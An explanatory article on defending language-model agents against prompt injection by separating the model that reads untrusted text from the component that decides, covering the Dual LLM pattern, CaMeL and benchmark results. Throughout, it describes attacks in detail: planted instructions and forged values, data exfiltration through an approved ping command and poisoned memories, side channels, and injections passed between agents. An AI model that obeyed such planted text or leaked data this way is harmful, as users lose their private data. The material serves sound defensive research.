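# Separating what a model reads from what a system decides, as a defence against manipulated inputs

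## What is separated from what, and against which attacks

Separating what a model reads from what a system decides is a way to build AI systems that have to act on text from strangers. A language model reads an email, a web page or a customer's letter, and a different component decides whether the system sends a message, pays a bill or turns down a request. That component receives only a short record with fixed fields, or an answer chosen from a fixed list. It never sees the original text or any free prose the model wrote about it.

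*Untrusted input* is any text, image or data that someone other than the user or the operator can write. The *reading model* processes this input and passes on its output. The *decision layer* is the component that makes the final decision. It can be a set of rules in ordinary code, a module that weighs ethical considerations, a checker that approves or blocks actions, or a second language model that never reads untrusted input.

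Take a shop that lets a language model read letters from customers who want their money back. A customer can slip a sentence into the letter that addresses the model and tells it to approve the claim. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, the customer has carried out a *prompt injection*. A customer can also just write that a lamp arrived broken when it did not. *Poisoned input* covers both cases: someone plants content to change what the system does, whether the content gives an order or only tells a lie. (Poisoned training data, which corrupts a model before it has read any letter, is a separate problem.)

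### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

At a refund desk without any separation, the software joins the shop's instructions and the customer's letter into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds it to the model. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same whether the shop or the customer wrote the token.

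Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that the comparison is dangerous, because parameterised queries stop a database from running input as a command, while a language model only predicts the next token and has no distinction between input and commands to enforce.

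Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point about embeddings into a theorem. Pick one of the model's internal representations and ask whether it came from the trusted or the untrusted part of the input. If both are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

P = ½ (1 − TV)

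where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9 the guesser errs 5% of the time, and only at 1 does the error vanish. For raw embeddings the distance cannot reach 1, since instructions and letters share words like "the" and "should". For the deeper layers, where the model has had a chance to use context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The theorem also leaves open how large the error is in any particular model. It rules out a guarantee, then, and the frequency of failure is a question for experiments.

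Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether tags or writing style determine which role a model assigns to a text. Chat systems wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark its role: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or the output of a tool such as a web search. The researchers wrapped the same web text in each of these five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal states. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. So the scores depended more on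 the style of the passage, which an attacker can imitate, than on the tag, which an attacker cannot change.

The same measure, applied beyond the single gardening conversation, also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when it measured the most.

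Developers often respond by fencing off the letter with delimiters or adding a warning about it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, a paper from 2024 that gave a formal definition of the missing property for single exchanges with a model, also tested prompt wording and further training as remedies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give the reason in a formula. Let q be the probability that a defence leaves the forbidden content where the model can see it. The overall risk is

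R = q · p_open + (1 − q) · p_closed

where p_open is the chance of a violation when the content is visible and p_closed the chance when it is gone. A delimiter removes nothing, so q is 1 and everything rests on p_open, which is to say on how the model happens to behave. Deleting the content makes q equal to 0, and what remains is the chance that the model comes up with the forbidden output unaided.

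A model's behaviour is a poor thing to rely on against *adaptive attacks*, in which attackers adjust to the defence they face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to bypass 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's own rules). Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

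### Why a summary does not help

Suppose the reading model summarises the letter in three sentences and another model decides from that summary. If an injection in the letter worked, the customer in effect dictated the summary. The deciding model receives the summary and the shop's rules in one token sequence, so it is in the same position as the reading model was. Nothing in the summary shows whether the reading model composed a sentence or copied it from the letter. The risk may even be greater than before, because the summary comes from inside the system and a designer may well label it as trusted.

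In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) list prompt injections that spread from one agent to the next among the threats to multi-agent systems. They argue more broadly that components that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Their paper presents a research agenda rather than measurements. They also say that designers keep using free text between components because it lets agents handle tasks that nobody foresaw.

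Replacing the deciding model with ordinary code solves only part of this problem. A program that searches the summary for the word "damaged" will not follow an instruction, but the customer can still influence which words it finds.

### The general design

The remedy is to put something narrower than prose between reading and deciding:

untrusted input → reading model → narrow channel → decision layer

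The channel carries *structured facts*, a record with named fields. A *typed field* can hold only a number, a yes/no value or one of a fixed list of options. A *free-text field* can hold any string. Ordinary code checks the record against its schema (the definition of its fields) and discards whatever does not fit. The decision layer then combines the record with trusted input, here the shop's refund rules and order history.

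The designer has to assume that the reading model may be entirely under the customer's control by the time it fills in the record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares this with how an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate monitor checks each request against a policy, regardless of how the program came to make it. The paper grants that a more robust model reduces the burden on such a monitor, and adds that the check works the same whether a bad request comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own objectives. Pant and colleagues exempt this kind of system from their theorem, provided that the trusted and untrusted parts meet only at a constrained interface, or that a mechanism outside the model authorises the actions.

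The usual threat model is narrow. Alpay and Alpay assume that the attacker can write retrieved documents and tool outputs, but can't edit the developer's instructions, the defence's code or the model's weights. For the refund desk, this means that customers can write anything they like in their letters but can't change anything else.

### Non-interference, and why a useful system gives part of it up

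The strongest thing one could ask of the design is that the letter makes no difference at all. Write t for the trusted input, u for the untrusted input and D(t,u) for the decision. *Non-interference* holds if, for every t,

D(t,u) = D(t,u′) for all u and u′

The idea is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of information in agents, traces it to Biba's rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require high-integrity inputs. In *Information Integrity Policies*, Li, Mao and Zdancewic state the rule formally as a requirement that "tainted" inputs must not affect "untainted" outputs.

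For some tasks, a system's decisions can be completely independent of untrusted input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses an informal policy that treats a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. An order to forward the day's letters to the warehouse can meet that standard, because the step is the same whatever the letters contain. A refund can't, because the decision depends on what the customer wrote. If none of the desk's decisions depended on the letters, it would have no reason to read them. Pant and colleagues make the same point about language models in general, noting that a ban on all influence from untrusted input would rule out ordinary question answering.

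The letter's contents can still influence the decision even if the decision layer only uses them as a condition and never copies them anywhere. In a code example from Li and colleagues, a trusted variable y starts as false, and the program sets it to true if an untrusted variable x is true. No statement copies x into y, yet y ends up with the value of x. The rule "if damaged, pay" has the same form.

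What the design can offer is a weaker property. Write r(u) for the record that the reading model makes from the letter. If the record is the only connection, then

r(u) = r(u′) implies D(t,u) = D(t,u′)

Two letters that produce the same record lead to the same decision, however different their wording. Alpay and Alpay define a version of this property for systems that involve chance. It requires the probability of a violation to differ by no more than a small amount ε between an attacker's text and a harmless one that contains the same permitted information.

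Their definition treats the permitted information as fixed by the policy. At a refund desk, however, a language model extracts that information, and an attacker can try to manipulate the model. The guarantee covers what happens after the record exists, but not whether the record is correct.

Li and colleagues use the term *endorsement* for letting tainted data through after a check. One of their examples is a digital signature, which gives the program some evidence of where the data came from. In another, a function accepts a number from anyone, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and marks the result as trusted. This second check is weaker because the number can still be false even though its form is acceptable, and typed fields are endorsement of the same kind.

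### What a narrow channel limits

If the channel allows K different records, each record carries at most log₂ K bits of information about the letter, and nothing the decision layer does can add to that. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider use the term *contamination* for information that passes from untrusted inputs to trusted outputs. They cite earlier work by Newsome, McCamant and Song, who measured an attacker's influence over a program as the logarithm of the number of outputs the program can produce.

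The bound measures influence, not harm. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program outputs 1 if a trusted bit and an untrusted bit differ, and 0 if they agree. The contamination is only one bit, but changing the untrusted bit always reverses the output. One bit of contamination could likewise reverse any decision with two outcomes.

The refund desk shows both sides of this. The reading model returns two fields:

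| Field | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| damaged | yes or no | 2 |
| amount | whole dollars from 0 to 200 | 201 |

That makes 2 × 201 = 402 possible records, or about 8.7 bits. A 200-character remarks field limited to lower-case letters and spaces could carry about 950 bits, which is more than enough to hold an instruction.

The decision layer looks up the order in the shop's own database. If the record reads "damaged: yes", it pays the stated amount, up to the price of the item, to the account that paid for the order. The account number never passes through the channel. A customer can ask for the money to be sent elsewhere, but the two fields cannot express that request. In Alpay and Alpay's terms, q is 0 for that attack at the entrance to the decision layer. Because of the cap, only 41 different payments are possible for a lamp that cost $40, from nothing to the full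 price, so the letter has at most 5.4 bits of influence over the money.

The customer can still get "damaged: yes" into the record. An injection could make the reading model fill in "yes" for a letter that never mentions damage. A lie would also work, because even a flawless reading model would copy it into the record. The decision layer cannot distinguish either case from an honest claim without evidence that the customer does not control, such as a warehouse report on the returned lamp. The limits also apply per letter, so someone who can send ten letters about ten orders gets ten chances.

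The narrow record also limits honest customers. It has no field for a complaint that a lamp is the wrong colour, or for a request for a replacement instead of money.

### Five ways across

An attack can still get from the untrusted input to the decision by five routes:

1. A false value: the record is well formed and untrue, as when it lists an intact lamp as damaged.
2. Instructions in a free-text field: a language model in the decision layer reads a string that the attacker wrote or shaped.
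3. A choice among permitted steps: the attacker steers the system towards an action that the rules allow and that does harm in this case.
4. A side channel: information gets through outside the record, for instance in a delay, an error or a refusal.
5. Tampering: the attacker changes the schema, the labels that mark which sources are trusted, or the decision layer itself.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case that shows how much harm a permitted step can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but the network command ping was on its approved list, with no restrictions on its arguments. An injection hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out as part of the address lookup that ping performs.

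Side channels are hard to close completely. *Causality Laundering* (2026) deals with one that a defence creates. When a monitor refuses a tool call, the refusal carries information that can influence the agent's next call. The paper's own monitor tracks that influence, but the paper does not claim full non-interference for timing or for what an agent can infer from the path a program takes, on the grounds that the reasoning inside a language model is too opaque to trace. At the refund desk, a rule that automatically pays small claims when the reading model fails to answer in time would create such a channel. A customer could get a claim paid by making the model stall, without getting any false value into the record.

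Tampering has happened, although the usual threat model assumes that attackers cannot do it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories", which one would expect to hold the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

A label can also be wrong without anyone having changed it. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor for tool calls with a mathematically verified core. It requires the application to supply correct schemas and classify its sources correctly, and warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. For example, if customers can edit a notes column in the shop's order database, a trusted lookup can return untrusted text. The proofs about the core do not protect against this, or against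 the shop leaving a requirement out of its policy.

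## Two language models, only one of which reads outside text

The refund desk can leave its decisions to ordinary code because the shop knows in advance what its customers will ask for. But a personal assistant gets open-ended requests, such as to summarise an email, move a meeting or find a file, and it needs a language model to turn them into steps. Its decision layer is therefore a language model, and untrusted text must never reach it.

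Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed an assistant of this kind in an April 2023 blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He assumed that nobody had a reliable fix for the models themselves, and asked which parts of an assistant could still be built responsibly. He argued that a model that reads untrusted input must not be able to take actions an attacker could abuse. If the prompt might also contain private data, the model must not produce outbound links or images either, because their web addresses can be used to send that data to an attacker. Those rules exclude most of what people want from an assistant, so he divided the work between two models.

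The *privileged model* is the decision layer. It receives the user's request, plans the steps and has access to tools. The *quarantined model* is the reading model. It reads outside text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, connects the two, runs the tools and talks to the user. A language model uses a tool by writing a command in an agreed format, which ordinary code then finds in the model's output and executes. The controller does this only for the privileged model, so it does not execute commands that appear in the quarantined model's output.

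### Willison's example, step by step

In Willison's example, the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

| Step | Privileged model sees | Quarantined model sees | Controller holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller forwards the user's request | the request | nothing | the request |
| 2. The privileged model orders the latest email under the name $VAR1, and the controller fetches it | the name $VAR1 | nothing | the email |
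| 3. The privileged model orders a summary of $VAR1, and the controller replaces the name with the email's text | the name $VAR1 | the order and the full email | the email |
| 4. The quarantined model writes a summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2 | a notice that the summary is ready | its own summary | the email and the summary |
| 5. The privileged model orders the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text | the name $VAR2 | nothing new | the finished message |

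The variable names are opaque references. The privileged model can pass them around but can't look up what they stand for.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox. The quarantined model may follow it and write a deletion command instead of a summary. The controller stores that command as $VAR2, like any other text, and the user sees it where the summary should be. The privileged model issues the same commands as it would for a harmless email, because its prompt is the same. The steps in this example therefore satisfy non-interference, but the text shown to the user does not.

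### What may reach the privileged model

Willison's rule is that unfiltered output from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged model, with an exception for output that the controller can verify, such as a label from a fixed set. If the quarantined model sorts emails into "invoice", "invitation" and "other", the controller can check its answer against the list and reject anything else. An attacker who has taken over the quarantined model can still pick the wrong label, but can't use it to send the privileged model an instruction, because the designer wrote all three labels.

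A summary is free text, so there is no comparable check for it. Willison treats it as no safer than the original email, no matter how many models have processed the text.

### The costs Willison named

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" and expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He worried most about the complexity, because a developer adding a feature could accidentally pass untrusted text to the privileged model and undo the whole protection. The design also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy. That assumption fails when someone tricks the user into pasting in text from elsewhere.

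An injection can also target the user. Nothing in the design checks the displayed summary for deception, and language models are good at writing persuasive text. An injection could make the quarantined model encode private data from its prompt as an unreadable string, then invent a reason for the user to paste it into a website. Banning links does not prevent this, because the user does the copying. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to detect injections, but he thought a model that warns about suspicious copy-and-paste requests might be worthwhile, since a false alarm does little damage. He had less faith in asking the user to approve every action, because people would soon click "OK" without reading, and an assistant that needs constant approval saves them little work.

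### The right steps with the wrong values

Two years later, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced a system called CaMeL identified a gap that Willison had missed. He quoted the passage in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) and accepted the criticism. The paper's example is a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. With Willison's variables, the plan would look like this:

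1. Find the meeting notes and store them as $VAR1.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name from $VAR1, and store it as $VAR2.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from $VAR1, and store it as $VAR3.
4. Fetch the document named $VAR2 and store it as $VAR4.
5. Send $VAR4 to $VAR3.

An attacker who can write in the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address in step 3. The attacker could also replace Bob's address in the notes, without injecting any instruction. Either way, step 5 sends the document to the attacker. If the attacker changes the document's name instead, Bob receives a file that the user never meant to share. In each case, the plan still matches the user's request, and the controller carries it out correctly. The privileged model can't detect the problem because it receives only variable names. A format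 check on $VAR3 wouldn't help, since the attacker's address is a valid email address. CaMeL addresses this by recording where each value came from and checking that record before a tool uses the value.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe the gap as the difference between control flow and data flow. The Dual LLM design fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't protect the values passed to those tools, or the values that decide which branch of a plan the system takes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on verifying CaMeL's plans, makes the same distinction.

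The wrong value can also be the body of a message. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed such a case with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. Dongol counts a leak only if it would not occur in a reference agent that follows the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. In the example, the plan reads a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, has the quarantined model write a reply from both, and sends it to the attacker. The reference agent would base the reply on the email alone. After an injection, the model quotes the notes in its reply, and the plan sends them out. The design stops the injection from adding a tool call, but the planned call is enough to leak the notes. Withholding the notes from the quarantined model would prevent this attack, but its replies could then never draw on them.

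### When the plan depends on what the assistant finds

Willison's post opens with a user who wants to add the tasks from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. The Dual LLM design can handle that, because the privileged model can refer to the tasks by a variable name without reading them. It could not carry out the tasks, because the privileged model would have to read them to choose the tools. Foerster and colleagues consider such jobs, where the untrusted text specifies the steps, a fundamental limitation of the approach. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also criticises building the split into an agent's architecture as a rigid design choice.

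Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty because they normally look at the screen before every action. Foerster and colleagues built one whose privileged model never sees the screen. That model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, and a quarantined vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use well-defined tools such as an email sender, averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches.

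On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When k is greater than one, this is an upper bound on performance, because it assumes someone can pick out a successful attempt.

The researchers also attacked their own agent, which they had deliberately built without CaMeL's checks on data. In one attack, which they call *branch steering*, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for finding and clicking cookie notices, so the vision model returns the coordinates of the fake one and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. As with Bob's address, the attacker gets the system to use a false value, in this case screen coordinates. This attack is harder to prevent because a rule can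 restrict who may receive an email, but a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

### Other patterns, and what each gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, so they look for narrower agents that are still useful. Five of their six patterns, including the Dual LLM, limit how outside text can affect an agent's actions. The sixth deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply. The paper describes how the patterns would apply to ten applications, but does not measure attack success or lost performance.

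The *action-selector* is the strictest design. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. Injections in outside text can't reach the model, but the chatbot will also refuse reasonable requests that its developers didn't foresee. A file-finding assistant built this way would lose most of the flexible search that makes a language model attractive.

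With *plan-then-execute*, the agent may read the results of its tools, but it must first commit to a list of tool calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a boss whose address it already knows, the plan is to read the calendar and write to that address. An injection in the calendar can change the message but not the recipient. Bob's document was exposed because his address came from the notes. The drawback is that the agent can't use the result of one step to choose the next. A database assistant, for example, can no longer look at the results of a query and decide whether they answer the question. A short list of harmless-looking commands doesn't guarantee safety either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if an agent is allowed to find and move files, an injection could make it move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

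*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate model with no tools and then combines the answers. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, each model outputs only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could do the same with a real invoice, and the file can't affect how the system treats the others. This works only for tasks that can be split by document, and someone has to decide beforehand what to ask about each one. A product recommender that sorts reviews into fixed categories will miss any quality outside them.

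How much usefulness an application loses under the Dual LLM pattern depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, since it shouldn't be taking new instructions from emails anyway. Summarising job applications is harder. The privileged model writes a template with gaps, such as one for how many more years of experience the best candidate has, and a program that calculates the missing values. Quarantined models read the individual résumés and supply the numbers. Getting a good template may take the user considerable effort, and a manipulated résumé can still cause the model reading it to report too many years.

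A programming agent loses more, because it has to work without explanations or examples. In the safest version the paper considers, the agent never sees outside documentation or code, only a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. According to the paper, an injection is unlikely to survive sufficiently strict formatting. Willison (2025) wondered whether a 30-character function name could still work as an instruction. His doubt is reasonable, because 30 lower-case letters and underscores can carry about 143 bits, compared with less than two for a choice among three labels.

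In *code-then-execute*, the pattern that CaMeL uses, the privileged model writes a full program that calls the tools and the quarantined models. The program can express more complicated tasks than a list of steps, but on its own it doesn't protect the values either. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rewrite the request about the boss's schedule as a program, an injection in the calendar can still change the text of the email.

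## CaMeL: a program fixed in advance and data with tracked sources

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes part of that gap by checking the values as well as fixing the program. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. CaMeL keeps the privileged and quarantined models of the Dual LLM pattern and puts an interpreter between them and the tools. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy determines from those records whether a tool may run.

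### How a request becomes a checked tool call

The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, then writes a program in a restricted version of Python. According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models already write it well. The program can contain conditions and loops, but the results that tools later return cannot add code to it.

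When the program needs a fact from a text, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the text and returns a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address. This job is easier than planning, so a smaller model can do it, possibly on the user's own machine. If it runs there, the privileged model's provider sees the user's request but not their emails.

The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program piece by piece. It attaches labels called *capabilities* to each value, which record the value's sources and its permitted readers. If the program computes a value c from two others, a and b, then c depends on both, and the cautious rule is

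sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If the quarantined model summarises a salary list that only the user may read together with a memo that the whole team may read, the summary has both documents as sources, so only the user may read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their capabilities, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. This stops the leak in Dongol's example, where a planned reply to an attacker ends up quoting the user's private notes. The reply draws on the notes, so the attacker isn't among its permitted readers. But the labels record which texts the quarantined model was given, not which ones it used, so the same policy would also stop a harmless reply written from the same two texts.

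### A forged address in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The document is a budget, and the user's cloud drive already lists Bob as a reader of the document. The email policy allows an attachment only if the recipient may read it; otherwise, the system must ask the user. Several people can edit the meeting notes, and an attacker has planted text in them that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

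| Step in the program | Resulting value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | the notes, including the planted text | notes | the user and the meeting's participants |
| Extract the document's name | "Budget" | notes | the user and the meeting's participants |
| Extract Bob's address | the attacker's address | notes | the user and the meeting's participants |
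| Fetch the document | the budget | drive, and notes for the name | the user and Bob |
| Send the document to the address | none, because the policy stops the call | | |

The attack succeeds until the last step, when the policy checks the recipient against the budget's permitted readers. The attacker is not one of them, so the attack fails whether the attacker used an injection or simply overwrote Bob's address in the notes.

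A simpler policy would accept only addresses from trusted sources. This would also stop the attacker, but Bob's real address comes from the same notes, so the user would have to approve the legitimate request too. The source label doesn't show whether an address is real or forged. Checking that requires a trusted record, such as a contact list or the drive's list of readers.

The attacker may also change the document's name. The policy stops the email if the new name belongs to a file that Bob is not allowed to read. Otherwise, Bob receives the wrong file without any rule being broken. Similarly, when the assistant sends today's schedule to the boss, the recipient is correct and the policy cannot detect that an injection changed the text.

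### What the AgentDojo tests found

AgentDojo simulates an office worker's tools and plants injections in the data those tools return. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same suite gives 949 attacks (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | email, calendar, cloud drive | 40 | 14 | 560 |
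| Slack | messages and web pages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Banking | payments, account details, files | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | hotels, restaurants, cars, flights | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL with an undefended agent, both using GPT-4o. They took CaMeL's figures from its paper because they couldn't fully reproduce them. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against the undefended agent and 0% of the time against CaMeL. When there was no attack, the undefended agent completed 83.0% of user tasks and CaMeL completed 53.6%. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, 54.5% compared with 50.0%. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL used a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

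Other figures for completed tasks vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, but this shouldn't be treated as the final figure because the headline figure in the CaMeL paper changed between versions. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code in which the agent completed 29 of 97 user tasks (30%) and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that processes a tool's output before that output exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the return format to every tool, as the original CaMeL evaluation had done. They ran CaMeL without policies, which would have added refusals, so their results show the loss from the fixed program alone. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark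 in which one agent delegates work to four specialists, this version's task completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to be better at planning without seeing tool outputs.

How much the user's request leaves open also matters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. Some requests specify everything, such as an address change that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a file, such as a request to pay a bill. The rest leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the last group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. CaMeL can't write a complete program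 for the to-do list because it would need to read the list first. It can write one for the bill, but the payee's account number then comes from the bill, and this creates the same problem for the policy as Bob's address did.

The 0% attack success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a plain filter, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. It let no attacks through on AgentDojo either, and the agent still completed 74.1% of its tasks. They take this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. This further supports that view, and the team warns against reading the result as general robustness.

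The differences between defences are clearer under adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, using only feedback on whether earlier versions had worked. This raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, from 0% to 28.0%. CaMeL remained the most effective of the ten defences tested, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Rewording an injection doesn't help against CaMeL because its policies check where a value came from, not how the surrounding text is phrased. Ma and colleagues note that this protection depends on correctly written policies.

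### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL keeps injections from adding steps to the program, and its policies restrict the values that the steps use. Neither protection applies to text that only misleads the user. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a report that contains a request to forward it to an outside address, the summary may repeat that request. The user may then forward the report by hand, even though the program ran correctly. Tallam and Miller suggest having another model check every answer for such instructions, and they cite accuracies above 90% on a standard language test. Willison, writing about CaMeL, considers even 99% a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

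Side channels are also difficult to stop with capabilities. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check a supplier's web page once for every unpaid invoice. The program fetches the page in a loop, and the policy allows each fetch because its arguments contain no confidential data. But whoever runs the page can count the visits in the server's log and learn how many invoices are unpaid. If the number lies between 0 and 15, a single run can reveal up to 4 bits. A policy that examines arguments does not prevent this leak, because the number only determines how often the tool runs.

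Tallam and Miller describe two more channels of this kind. A program may stop with an error only if a secret value meets some condition, which reveals one bit per run. It may also take longer for some values than for others. They recommend a strict mode for loops. If the number of repetitions depends on confidential data, this mode blocks any tool call that changes something, or asks the user first. They also suggest combining the repeated calls into one. Combining the calls is clearly better for the supplier's page, since a single visit would serve the user just as well and reveal less.

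Strict modes and cautious policies lead to more questions for the user. In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues concede that prompt injection is not fully solved and that users have to write and maintain the policies. They also mention the approval fatigue that Willison warned about in 2023. Willison's new example is Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. In the case of Bob's document, an approval request protects the user only if they notice that the address isn't Bob's.

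### Running CaMeL in a company

Tallam and Miller work at SentinelAI, a security company, and focus mainly on what happens when a large organisation adopts CaMeL. Each tool needs its own policy, so a company with hundreds of internal services would accumulate rules that overlap or contradict each other, with nobody keeping track of them all. Tallam and Miller recommend moving the rules into a single policy language with shared parts, such as a rule that files may only go to addresses within the company.

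Speed is another concern. They estimate one to two seconds per model call, so a request that needs the quarantined model to read ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They propose storing programs for common requests and using ordinary code to read data that already has a fixed format. They say this cut tokens and delays by up to half in internal tests, but give no details of the tests.

To reduce the number of approvals, they would sort actions by risk. Reading non-confidential data would need only a basic check of its source. Changes within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if an argument came from an untrusted source, and emails or payments would need full checks and multi-step approval. The idea is sensible, but the evidence they cite comes from tests of other access-control systems. Their example of a medium-risk action, moving a file to a shared folder,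 is also questionable because it resembles the attack that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned about, in which an injection makes an agent move sensitive files to a public drive.

CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, as the Dual LLM pattern does. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's first message for suspicious links and for phrases that try to override earlier instructions. But elsewhere in the paper they call such filters brittle and say they stop fewer than 30% of new jailbreak methods. Screening may catch a careless attacker, but it can't give the kind of guarantee that CaMeL gives for the rest of the process.

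### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection also depends on a single privileged model receiving a single trusted request. Many newer systems instead have a coordinating agent that passes tasks to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

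The database agent and the coordinator each ran the same program as they would have without the attack. The coordinator's program put the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent what to send. The notification agent treated that sentence as the user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction by passing from one agent to the next.

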